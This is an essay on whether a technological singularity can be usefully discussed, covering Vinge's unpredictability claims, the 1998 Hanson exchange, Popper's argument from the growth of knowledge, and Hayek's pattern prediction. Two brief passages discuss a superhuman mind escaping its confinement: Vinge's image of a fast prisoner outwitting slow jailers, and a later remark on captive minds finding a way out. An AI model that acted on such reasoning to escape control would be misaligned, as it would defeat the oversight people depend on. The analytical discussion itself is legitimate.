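# Can a technological singularity be usefully discussed if its details cannot be predicted?

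## What a singularity is and what is said to be unpredictable about it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical change, driven by technology and usually by superhuman minds, so large that earlier ways of projecting the future stop working. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its name and its best-known form in the 1980s and 1990s. Later writers have used the word in several other senses. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on the dangers of advanced AI, people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend) now seldom use the term.

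The word "singularity" has gone out of fashion, but the idea remains. People who expect a singularity often say that nobody can foresee what comes after it. If they are right, there seems to be little left to discuss. Yet they also write essays about the event, estimate its probability and recommend ways to prepare. Whether they contradict themselves depends on exactly what they think is unpredictable.

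### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

The British statistician I. J. Good published the core of the argument in 1965, and Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes it at length. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good described what he thought would follow and named the condition on which a good result would depend, and nothing in his argument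 makes the outcome unknowable.

Vinge came to the subject through fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in the magazine *Analog* in 1966, is about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence. Vinge proposed a sequel about a human being raised to superhuman intelligence, but the editor, John W. Campbell Jr., rejected it, saying that no one could write such a story. Classics of Science Fiction's *If we can't imagine human superintelligence can we describe it in fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's reason silly, since his magazine had described space travel and atomic bombs well before either existed.

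That reply seems only half right. A writer can work out roughly what a rocket will do from known physics, but a character much cleverer than the author needs ideas the author has never had. Campbell's objection, though, covers only the view from inside such a mind. A writer can still describe such a mind from outside, or describe the world it leaves behind. Vinge later did something similar in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), where, as the SF Encyclopedia notes, people in suspended time skip over the period in which the singularity apparently happened.

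In a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, Vinge turned the storyteller's difficulty into a claim about history. He wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. He added that anyone who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead now had to include a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage.

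The 1993 essay, which Vinge first presented at a NASA symposium, gives the fuller account. Superhuman intelligence might come from computers that "wake up", from large networks together with their users, from very close links between people and machines, or from biological improvement of the brain. Such minds would speed up progress, including progress towards still better minds. Vinge compared the size of this step to the gap between animals and people. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, while humans can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He wrote that after a comparable step "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

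Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind better in kind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which would probably not produce any human insight even if it ran at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog time. The case for unpredictability relies on strong superhumanity, because a weakly superhuman mind would reach familiar sorts of conclusions, only sooner than people do.

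The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving smoothly. The function 1/x has one at zero, because its values grow without limit as x approaches zero and it has no value at zero itself. Vinge (2005) explained in a talk that he meant a place where some regularity fails and, by analogy with physics, where the rules change and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". He rejected the conclusion, drawn by many readers, that a technological singularity must involve something infinite. Saying that what lies beyond is less knowable is a much weaker claim than the 1983 comparison to a black hole.

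### Three claims under one word

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that the single word covered three separate claims:

- **Verticality:** technological change becomes extremely fast, so that a graph of progress runs almost straight up.
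- **Superintelligence:** minds appear that far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
- **Unpredictability:** people living beforehand cannot know what the world will be like afterwards.

Any one of these can hold while the other two fail. If factories copied themselves, doubling in number every month, but made only goods already in today's catalogues, change would be very fast, but no superhuman mind would be behind it and anyone could predict what the shops would sell. Alternatively, a machine might outthink every living mathematician but need a year and a power station for each answer, and its owners might ask it only to settle a published list of conjectures. It would be superintelligent, at least in its abilities, but the world would change no faster than before, and everyone would know what sort of thing the machine would produce next.

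Events can be unpredictable even when they involve neither rapid change nor great intelligence. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote of "singular points" at which an imperceptible push decides a large outcome. His examples included a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside and a spark that sets a forest alight. Prediction fails at such points, which existed long before modern technology.

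Some versions of the idea have only some of these features. The physicist Stanislaw Ulam recalled the mathematician John von Neumann speaking, in the 1950s, of an approaching "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. That version combines very fast change with an unknowable aftermath, but Vinge thought it left out the essential cause, a mind smarter than human. Good's version includes fast change and a superhuman mind, but not unknowability. The same is true of the definition in a much later sceptical paper. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) disputes the assumptions about growth behind the claim that self-improving artificial agents will soon be many times more intelligent than an ordinary person. One can accept or reject such an explosion without taking a view on what could be known about its results.

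In his reply to commentators, Vinge kept two of the three claims. He held that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He treated verticality as a likely side effect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later sorted the field in a similar way (Yudkowsky 2007). He described three schools of thought, built around accelerating change, an "event horizon" beyond which nobody can predict the future, and the intelligence explosion, and gave each a moderate core claim and a strong one. The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computing power to the year 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out such forecasts. Someone who projects a trend to a particular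 date and then says that nothing can be known has therefore switched from one theory to another.

### How much is supposed to be unknowable

Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future who also took part in the 1998 exchange, separated three pictures of the event. In a *transcension*, people turn themselves into something wholly different, by augmenting their bodies and brains or by moving their minds into computers. An *inflexion point* is the moment at which progress is fastest, halfway up an S-shaped curve, after which it slows. A *prediction horizon* is the date beyond which people today can no longer predict or understand much of what happens. (By the time of his later survey, Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature.)

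An inflexion point is a fact about the world, and historians with good enough data could locate it afterwards. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Hibbert, Eder and colleagues define the singularity this way and contrast it with Vinge's prediction horizon, which they expect to recede as time passes. A prediction horizon depends partly on who is predicting. In a 1997 mailing-list message, Bostrom drew out an odd consequence of defining the singularity by unpredictability. Under that definition, no singularity occurs for a person who finds a way to make a meaningful prediction, even if every machine and institution changes exactly as it does for everyone else.

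The transcension worried Sandberg most. It is the most overwhelming of the three, and he had watched people use it to end discussions by saying that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards. That claim rules out learning more, which does not follow from knowing little now. The claim does not follow from the definition of a singularity either. If earlier ways of projecting the future stop working, a person who relied on extending trend lines has lost a method, but whether other methods survive requires a separate argument.

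Vinge's own position was less absolute than his imagery. He noticed that the 1998 commentators objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, and in reply he divided it into a mild form and a strong one. He called the mild form "still very credible". It holds that technology and progress in a superhuman world would be different in quality and less knowable than in the past. His intuition also favoured the strong form, that humans could not understand such beings at all, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument for it and that a more level-headed view seemed increasingly plausible to him.

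Vinge kept speculating anyway, for a practical reason. In a "soft takeoff" the transition takes years, while in a "hard takeoff" it might take less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning. If the takeoff is soft, he wrote, thinking about what superhumans might be like is "a matter of life and death". In a message from the same month, Vinge (1998) ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff first and no singularity at all second, the latter because people never learn to manage complex software. The ranking implies that he thought the future was very hard, but not impossible, to predict.

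### Kinds of prediction

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of prediction as one. A *specific prediction* names a particular event, device, number or date, such as "the 8.15 train will arrive at 9.02". A *structural prediction* names a kind of pattern, limit or outcome that is consistent with many different details, such as "the roads out of the city will be jammed on the Friday before a long holiday". Someone can predict the jam without knowing which cars will be in it. The economist Friedrich Hayek called structural prediction "pattern prediction".

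A *conditional forecast* is a prediction of what will happen if a stated condition holds, without a claim that it will hold. For example, milk will go sour if someone leaves it out of the fridge for a week. If the milk stays in the fridge, the forecast is untested rather than wrong. Studies of what physics allows are conditional forecasts. As Bostrom puts it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, they show at best what will happen given that people want it to happen.

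Good argues that if someone builds a machine better than people at designing machines, we should expect a runaway of some kind. This forecast is conditional and structural, whereas the dates that Good and Vinge also offered are specific predictions. A wrong date would neither refute nor support the conditional argument, but a claim that survives every missed date is not worth much unless it could be shown wrong in some other way.

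Few forecasts deserve certainty, so forecasters use probabilities, from 0 to 100 per cent, to express how strongly they expect an event. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives rain a 70 per cent chance and the day stays dry, 70 may still have been the right number. The better test is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If she says 70 per cent on 200 days and it rains on about 140 of them, she is well calibrated at that level; if it rains on only 100, she has been overconfident.

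Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Nobody can check calibration on a single case, so for an event that happens at most once, the best available evidence is how the same people or methods have done on similar questions.

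Whether people can usefully discuss a singularity whose details they cannot predict is therefore really three questions. Can anyone know anything about it in advance, even if only a pattern or an if-then claim? Have people had such knowledge about earlier technologies before their details were known? Would such knowledge help anyone decide what to do?

These questions can have different answers. Astronomers know that the Sun will eventually swell and scorch the Earth, but nobody's plans for next year depend on it. Knowledge might also be possible in principle even if the people who claim to have it keep getting things wrong. As Bostrom (1997) observed in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, the thesis that humans can know nothing at all about superintelligence is itself a philosophical proposition, so pessimists about the first question have to argue for their answer too.

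## Two arguments that nothing useful can be known in advance

There are two arguments for the view that nobody can know anything useful about a singularity in advance. Vinge's starts from the superiority of the minds that would bring it about. The other comes from a book about theories of history by the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who argued that history depends on discoveries and that nobody can know a discovery before someone makes it. Both men had a good point about particular choices and discoveries, but it is much harder to show that we can know nothing at all in advance.

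### The argument from greater minds

Vinge did not set his reasoning out in steps, but his remarks fit together roughly like this:

1. Anyone who could predict exactly what a superior mind will choose would be at least as good at choosing as that mind.
2. Humans are not as good at choosing as superhuman minds.
3. So humans cannot predict exactly what superhuman minds will choose.
4. If superhuman minds appear, their choices will shape the future.
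5. So if superhuman minds appear, humans can know nothing useful about the future.

Chess makes the first premise plausible. If a club player could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, she could play those moves in her own games and be as strong as Deep Blue. She is much weaker than that, so she cannot always predict its moves.

The principle applies only to the choices in which the superiority shows. A club player will guess many of Deep Blue's moves correctly because they are forced or obvious, but she will lose if she misses just the few that win the game. She could predict every move by first running a copy of the program, but then she would be as strong as Deep Blue for as long as she kept the copy. Without the copy, she can still be almost certain that she will lose, though she cannot say how. Later writers call this combination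 Vingean uncertainty.

There are reasons to doubt the claim that superhuman minds will shape the future. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the 1998 exchange, thought it assumed a "dominant" AI, one that takes control of every area in which people care about being in charge. Very intelligent beings may have no such ambition, and he gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Humans and bacteria could both be called the dominant species on Earth, since they mostly compete for different things. If machines wanted something that people do not, parts of human life might go on as predictably as before. Vinge liked the comparison and added that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, although "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind. Max More, another commentator, expected even a great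 mind to need money, allies and time for experiments, so it would work largely at the pace of slower organisations.

These replies imply that greater minds would determine less of the future, but not that they would determine only a small part of it. An unpredictable agent can make a forecast wrong without controlling everything.

The argument is weakest at its last step. Humans might still know something useful about a mind whose exact choices they cannot predict, just as the club player has good reason to expect defeat. To conclude that they can know nothing useful, Vinge needed the stronger premise that humans cannot understand superhuman minds at all, and he relied on an analogy to support it.

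### The goldfish

When Kelly (1995) asked Vinge in *Singular Visionary* what a singularity meant for a culture, Vinge said he used the word because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". In a 2012 interview with the magazine Lightspeed, he sharpened his comparison with the gap between animals and people. If a time machine brought Mark Twain into the 21st century, someone could explain our world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. People could understand the consequences of past inventions, even the surprising ones, but Vinge thought they would understand the world after superhuman intelligence no better than a goldfish understands ours.

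The example conflates understanding with prediction. Twain could understand our world once he was in it, but nobody supposes he could have predicted it in 1880. A goldfish that swims up when a hand appears over the tank predicts food without understanding anything about its owner. Vinge's comparison is about understanding, so someone could accept it and still doubt his conclusion about what anyone can know in advance.

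Hanson objected that the comparison assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that no creature can understand another much higher up. He thought this ignored most of what the sciences of mind have found. The best theories of language, logic and computation sharply distinguish general systems, which can express and work out a huge range of things, from far more restricted ones. On this view, goldfish fail to understand people because they lack abstract thought altogether, and humans are already general systems. Hanson added that groups understand things that no single member does, so a limit on how much complexity one person can grasp does not set the limit for humanity.

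Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made a similar point by comparing machines. Two computers with vastly different memory and speed still differ only in degree, whereas a computer and a wristwatch differ in kind. He saw no evidence of a second difference in kind above the human level.

This is a good reply to the idea that understanding is impossible in principle, but it gives less reason to expect understanding in practice. A patient person with enough paper could follow any computer program one instruction at a time. At one instruction per second, without sleeping, she would need almost 32 years to follow the billion instructions that a fast chip runs in about a second, and she might still not know why the answer was right. Generality also does not guarantee that people will think of the right concepts before events force them to.

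Hanson (1998) argued in *Incomprehensible Minds* that people can already imagine a "zoo of possible minds" and ask which kinds someone would want to build and which would win out in competition. Someone who believes in total incomprehension must also believe that the world will start producing minds outside this zoo before it has got far with the ones inside, and that those outside will be the important ones. Hanson found this hard to believe. He expected foresight to fade gradually into a fog of possibilities, as it always has, rather than end abruptly.

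Whether he was right depends on what people have not yet thought of, so neither side can prove its case by listing what people have already thought of. The pessimist's claim may be true, but it is a substantial claim about which concepts will matter, and it does not follow from the new minds' greater ability.

### What insects get right

After the thirteen commentaries and Vinge's reply, Hanson opened the subject to a mailing list for two weeks. There the programmer Finney (1998) considered an even less flattering comparison, in which people are to posthumans as insects are to people. Insects probably understand nothing, he wrote, so one should first ask what they have instead. Evolution has given them a model of the world that lets them find flowers, avoid predators and rest. The fair test is whether this model still serves those purposes when insects encounter humans.

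Finney thought a butterfly copes fairly well with people. It keeps away from large animals, and since some people do try to catch butterflies, it is right to treat people as a danger, which is all its model of them covers. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches live alongside humans and often do well at human expense. By analogy, people might draw some simple conclusions about posthumans while missing almost everything in posthumans' mental lives.

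The argument refutes the inference from "we are like insects to them" to "we can know nothing about them", but it does less to show that the knowledge would be useful. An insect that flees a raised hand has no defence against a factory-made poison, and insects' rules seem more reliable than they are if we count only the surviving species and not those wiped out when a marsh was drained. Insects also inherited their rules from ancestors that had dealt with large animals for millions of years. Humans have never met a superhuman mind, so they would have to reach their simple conclusions by reasoning rather than from long experience.

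### Uncertainty and the power to steer

Nielsen objected to the word "unknowable", which he read as "unpredictable", and noted that most predictions fall short of certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a high probability. Nielsen considered an event predictable to some degree if people have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. He thought it ridiculous to deny that a world with dominant AI is predictable in this sense. At the least, people could rule out some outcomes, for example by working out physical limits.

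Nielsen's standard is low, because there is no neutral way to treat all outcomes as equally likely. If we list two outcomes, that humanity survives or that it does not, each gets a probability of one half. If we split survival into "much as now" and "greatly altered", each of the three outcomes gets a third, and survival rises to two-thirds although nobody has learned anything. Unequal probabilities are therefore easy to produce, and their value depends on the evidence behind them. Forecasters of the 1996 election had polls and two centuries of earlier elections. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about the development of political and economic institutions after such a change.

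Bostrom argued that anyone who believes nothing can be known about the world after the singularity has no reason to try to make it go well, since nobody could foresee how present actions would affect the outcome. But he thought people could foresee some things. For example, the values of the first superintelligences might determine the broad course of events, an idea he called the track hypothesis.

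The claim that nothing can be known about the aftermath could be true even if it implies that nobody can steer toward a better outcome. But Vinge could not accept that implication without contradicting his 1993 essay. He wrote there that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" so that things happen in less harmful ways, though he admitted that it might be unclear which nudge is the right one. If people knew nothing about the aftermath, they would have no grounds for calling one set of conditions less harmful than another.

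In the same essay, Vinge confidently predicted that confining a superhuman mind would be impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One hour for the masters would be more than a century for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out eventually. Perhaps he was too confident, since thinking alone may not be enough to escape from some rooms. Still, he predicted what a faster mind would achieve without knowing how it would escape.

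### What was left of "unknowable"

In his 1998 reply, Vinge retreated to the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". He also described a kind of superhuman that people could imagine quite well, and that he found increasingly plausible. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a human being, but it would draw on extraordinarily good intuition produced by a vast amount of processing below awareness, much as people already depend on unconscious faculties.

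The milder claim satisfied Vinge's main critic on this point, Hanson, who wrote that Vinge evidently did not mean "unknowable" literally and that it was hard to object much to the new wording. They still disagreed about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that humanity's descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of improving their technology, but Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson wanted an argument for that. Nine days later Hanson gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

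That is a little harsh, since Vinge was still saying that forecasts of this change would be worse than forecasts of earlier ones. But he did not say how much worse, and such a comparison cannot show that discussion is pointless. In later interviews he returned to his stronger language. In 2008, as Orban records in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he placed himself more firmly than most people on the side of the event horizon and used the goldfish analogy again. He told another interviewer, Blaschke, that the world after the change is "intrinsically unknowable" to people before it. He may have been right, but repeating the analogy did not supply the decisive argument he had said he lacked.

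Even the strong claim applies only once superhuman minds are at work. Humans would bring about the approach to that point, and in his 1998 reply Vinge listed signs of it that people can look for without knowing what a superhuman would think. He was particularly worried about a future in which software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each doubling of the hardware adds the same small gain and large systems keep failing because of their complexity. He would bet on that future if engineers went on specifying every step of their programs. He would expect a singularity if they turned to less deterministic methods, closer to biology, and the most powerful systems might then be best described in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. Engineers now train neural networks instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, which is close to what he described. He also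 named lasting technological unemployment as a sign, as distinct from jobs moving between industries.

### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper needed no superhuman minds. His target was historicism, his name for the view that history follows laws or patterns from which people can predict its course. Karl Marx, who expected capitalism to break down and give way to socialism, was his leading example. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's account of how his case developed. By 1935 he had arguments that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he announced a refutation "for strictly logical reasons". McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out its five steps, which come to this:

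1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a theory, collapses.

People who expect a singularity have good reason to accept the premise that knowledge shapes history, since they think it will soon do so more than ever. McDonough illustrates the premise with antibiotics and with the economist Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing faster than the food supply. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about farming and birth control. The premise is also a general claim about how history works, and applying it to the future requires assuming that knowledge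 will keep growing and keep shaping history, which is itself a structural prediction.

The decisive premise is that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper thought this almost obvious, because if knowledge really grows, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He granted that this was not a proof, but said he had already given one. The proof concerns a predictor, human or machine, that tries to work out its own future results by scientific methods. Popper argued that the predictor can finish the calculation only when the results arrive, which is too late for a prediction.

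McDonough instead bases the premise on Popper's view that the world is more like a cloud than a clock. Someone can take a broken clock apart to find the fault, but clouds keep changing shape in ways that nobody could have predicted by inspecting them. Economists may therefore be able to predict the effect of a tax cut over the next year or so, but not over fifty years.

If the world is like a cloud, forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, at a rate that varies by subject and can be learned only from experience. The proof about self-prediction is stricter, but it applies only to knowledge that nobody has yet. A teacher can say in some detail what her pupils will know next summer because she already knows it, but humanity as a whole has no such teacher. Superhuman minds would also be unable to predict their own discoveries, however well they could predict ours.

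Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that logic alone cannot prove Popper's conclusion. Popper counts as "future knowledge" only what people do not know now. It follows trivially that nobody has such knowledge now, but it does not follow that anyone ever will. The article compares him to a professor who tells his students that they will get some exam questions wrong because they cannot know the answers to questions they cannot answer. The professor's reason is true, but the exam may not contain any questions they cannot answer.

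The criticism succeeds against the phrase "strictly logical reasons" but leaves the substance of the argument mostly intact. Mises Wire grants that the past is full of knowledge no one anticipated, and that the future will probably be the same. That support from experience is enough for most purposes, but it holds only to a degree, so the remaining question is how much of the future depends on unforeseen knowledge.

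Some parts of the future do not depend on what people will later discover. The number of people born in 2010, for example, sets an upper limit on the number of seventy-year-olds in 2080. New medicine may change how many of those people are still alive, but it cannot raise the number above that limit. Popper's conclusion that nobody can predict "the future course of history" holds if it means the whole course, including every important turn. It does not follow that nobody can predict any part of it. Mises Wire notes that Popper's argument does not rule out knowing in advance what Marx predicted.

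McDonough stresses that Popper qualified his argument as soon as he had stated it. Popper said the argument does not rule out every kind of social prediction, and gave the example of economic theories that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. His argument therefore doesn't apply to conditional forecasts, such as Good's forecast of an intelligence explosion. Good's forecast may be false, but Popper's argument is not a reason to think so.

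Whether a singularity is inevitable is a separate question. Vinge wrote in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will, because competition would defeat any attempt to stop it. In 1998 Yudkowsky thought it close to inevitable and also good. In his reply, Vinge admitted that this view strongly appealed to him, but noted that belief in something both good and inevitable had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true. Popper criticised this kind of belief in historical inevitability.

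### Foreseeing a solution without having it

Popper's argument is most persuasive when the prediction includes the discovery itself. Someone in 1700 who predicted the bicycle by describing two wheels in line, with pedals and a chain to drive the rear one, would have invented it rather than foreseen it. His premise would hold if every prediction about new knowledge were like this.

But people can expect a solution without having it. Mises Wire mentions that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. They predicted what the device would do but not how it would work. Such a prediction might be justified if nature already does the thing, as birds showed that flight is possible, or if several independent lines of work are converging on it. People can also know that a solution will never come. Since 1882 mathematicians have had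 a proof that nobody can construct a square equal in area to a given circle with ruler and compasses alone, so they know that no future geometry textbook will contain a correct method for doing it.

Such foresight can miss important details. People could know that television was coming without knowing when it would arrive, who would pay for the programmes or how it would affect elections. A problem that looks ready for solution may also turn out to be much harder than anyone thought. Predicting a solution therefore requires evidence, and the fact that many people are working on the problem is only weak evidence.

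McDonough answers Popper differently. He accepts that Popper's argument refutes Marx, but thinks it does not refute Oswald Spengler, the German writer who thought that every culture grows and declines like an organism. New knowledge, he observes, does not always change what people do. He imagines a woman, Mary, who has wrecked one relationship after another. A psychiatrist helps her see that she fears intimacy, but a year later, a few days before her wedding, she gets on a bus and disappears for a week. If the deeper course of a culture is as resistant to new knowledge as Mary's habits are, someone with the right intuition might foresee that course.

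Mary's case shows that the influence of knowledge on history has to be examined one subject at a time. The appeal to intuition is less helpful. McDonough reports that Spengler called his discoveries "true for me", but does not try to show that such intuitive knowledge exists. A forecast that avoids Popper's argument by giving up any claim to be scientific also gives other people no way to check it. It is also unclear whether habits as stubborn as Mary's would persist in a machine that can rewrite itself.

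McDonough's more useful observation is that Marx, by publishing his account of capitalism's weaknesses, showed capitalists what to fix and so helped to prevent the revolution he predicted. His forecast added to the knowledge he had failed to allow for. This is a serious problem for a historicist, but someone giving a warning may count it as a success. If an engineer reports that a bridge will fall unless the owners repair it, and they do, her forecast was useful even though the bridge didn't fall. A forecast can be useful because people can prevent what it predicts, provided its author stated the condition on which the prediction depends.

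### How far the limit reaches

Vinge's and Popper's arguments still rule out some specific predictions. Nobody can say in advance which moves a much better mind will make where its superiority matters, or what an unmade discovery will contain. Anything that depends on those details is also unpredictable, including the devices people will use, the firms and offices that will exist, the order of events and most of the dates. Even a careful, detailed account of daily life fifty years after a singularity would be fiction.

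Faster discovery would also bring the limit closer in calendar time. A forecast about some industry might normally stay usable for ten years before new knowledge overtakes it. If superhuman researchers made the same discoveries a hundred times faster, the forecast would be out of date in about five weeks. This is the strongest remaining part of Vinge's case, but it depends on how fast the change would be, which was the question Hanson could not get him to argue.

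Structural predictions avoid both arguments, but they can still be wrong. Malthus predicted that population would outrun food, without naming a particular famine, and his prediction failed because farmers learned to grow much more on the same land. We therefore have to ask whether such a prediction would still hold if someone very clever worked on the problem. For example, the more intelligent a captive mind is, the less likely it is that its guards can always contain it, and the more likely it is to find a way out if there is one.

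## Predicting a pattern without predicting its details

Hayek developed his account of pattern prediction because he thought economists would never have enough facts to predict particular prices. Its best-known statement is his 1964 essay *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*. Anyone who wants to know about the world after a singularity similarly cannot predict the details, so it matters how useful it is to predict only a pattern.

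### Hayek's rug and crystals

One of Hayek's examples was a patterned rug. If a friend tells you that the rug in the next room has a regular pattern, you don't know its colours or shapes, but you would be surprised to find a plain grey rug. Another example was a mineralogist who states that a certain mineral forms hexagonal crystals. This doesn't predict how large the next crystal will be or where it will be found, but a single cubic crystal of that mineral would be evidence against it.

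Hayek compared such knowledge to algebra. The equation x² + y² = r² describes every circle around a given point. Knowing that r is 3 lets us draw one of them, but even without r we know that we will not find a square. Hayek thought that scientists in many fields would never be able to fill in the values, so the equation would be their final result and not a means of calculating numbers. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on his method, quotes his favourite example, Darwin's theory of natural selection, which he said "describes merely a general pattern whose detail we can never fill in".

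Physicists can use statistical averages to predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) argued that averages are not enough for a market, because the result also depends on how the parts are connected and on what each buyer and seller happens to know. He gave the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. We could probably predict the result if we knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment, but nobody can know all that. However, a spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which one she is watching and know what kinds of action to expect.

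Hayek called pattern predictions "a second best" but insisted that they could be false. He attributed unemployment to a mismatch between where people spend money and where workers are. A government could not use this theory to work out which wages would cure the problem, but he accepted that the theory would be in doubt if a general rise in wages, with a constant money supply, did not lead to unemployment.

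Hayek mostly worried about missing data. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* points out that part of the theory may be missing too. If scientists don't know which factors matter or how they affect one another, they can predict only a fragment of the pattern. Forecasters of a singularity have no data from such a world, and they cannot be sure that today's theories include the factors that would matter most in it.

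### What a pattern is worth as evidence

A structural prediction rules out fewer outcomes than a specific one, so we usually learn less when it comes true. How much less depends on what other people expected.

Suppose a pattern has a probability of 90 per cent on one view of the future and 20 per cent on a rival view. If the pattern appears, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds on the first view by 90/20, or 4.5. If it does not appear, the theorem multiplies those odds by 10/80, which divides them by 8. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely would then give the first a probability of about 82 per cent if the pattern appeared and about 11 per cent if it did not.

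Suppose instead that the prediction is specific, and the first view gives an event a 30 per cent chance of happening in a particular year while the rival gives it 0.3 per cent. If the event happens, the odds favouring the first view over the rival are multiplied by 100, but if it doesn't, they fall by only about 30 per cent, because the first view already implied a 70 per cent chance that it wouldn't. A confident structural prediction can therefore put a theory at greater risk than a hesitant specific one, even though it sounds vaguer.

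Several patterns together can be strong evidence. Three correct predictions that each multiply the odds by 4.5 would together multiply them by about 91, provided that they are independent under each view. If one cause would produce all three, they provide little more evidence than one.

The same arithmetic shows when a pattern is too vague to test anything. Someone who expects a singularity and someone who expects ordinary progress might both give "AI will bring surprising changes" a probability of 99 per cent. The ratio is then 1, so fifty years of surprising news would not help anyone choose between the two views.

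Some loose predictions look bolder than that. A forecaster may predict a "transformation" and decide later what counts as one. Suppose ten different events would qualify, and a sceptic gives each an independent 10 per cent chance. The sceptic should then see about a 65 per cent chance of at least one, so its arrival would be little evidence against her. A forecaster may also leave out the date, so that no delay counts against the prediction. Spreading the probability over time fixes this. If a forecaster gives a singularity an even chance of arriving by 2045 and it hasn't arrived by then, the odds that she is right rather than a rival who said "never" should halve.

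*Lesser Degrees of Explanation* counts a pattern prediction as falsifiable if it rules out at least one event. That seems too generous, since a claim might rule out only something nobody expected. *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, a commentary on the 1964 essay, finds a "hard choice" between real insight into complex things and a narrow reading of Popper's demand that theories be open to refutation. The choice is easier if we ask for a likelihood ratio well away from 1 instead of a decisive refutation. But forecasters must write down their probabilities in advance, and for a singularity those probabilities will be matters of judgement.

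### Knowing the winner but not the moves

Some patterns are predictable because a capable agent is trying to bring them about. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how we become less sure of an agent's exact actions and more sure of their final outcome as the agent gets more intelligent.

Suppose a club player can guess a strong chess program's next move one time in three. Her chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is (1/3)⁴⁰, or about one in ten billion billion. The fixed one-in-three rate is a simplification. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, a set of slides on a statistical model of chess, makes the chance of a match depend on the player's rating and on how far one move stands out from the others. But even if she were right two times in three, her chance of guessing all 40 would be about one in 11 million. She can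 still be nearly certain that the program will beat her, because an enormous number of different games end in its victory.

Her confidence comes from the gap in skill. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by only 3.5 points to 2.5 (*Chess and Informatics*), so nobody could have been nearly certain of that result beforehand. Chess computers are now far stronger than any human player, and Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines* (2023) calls losing to one "normal and expected".

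Arbital uses an imaginary opponent to show what is odd about this state of mind. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down a probability for every legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. In any given position, you have the same beliefs about either program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

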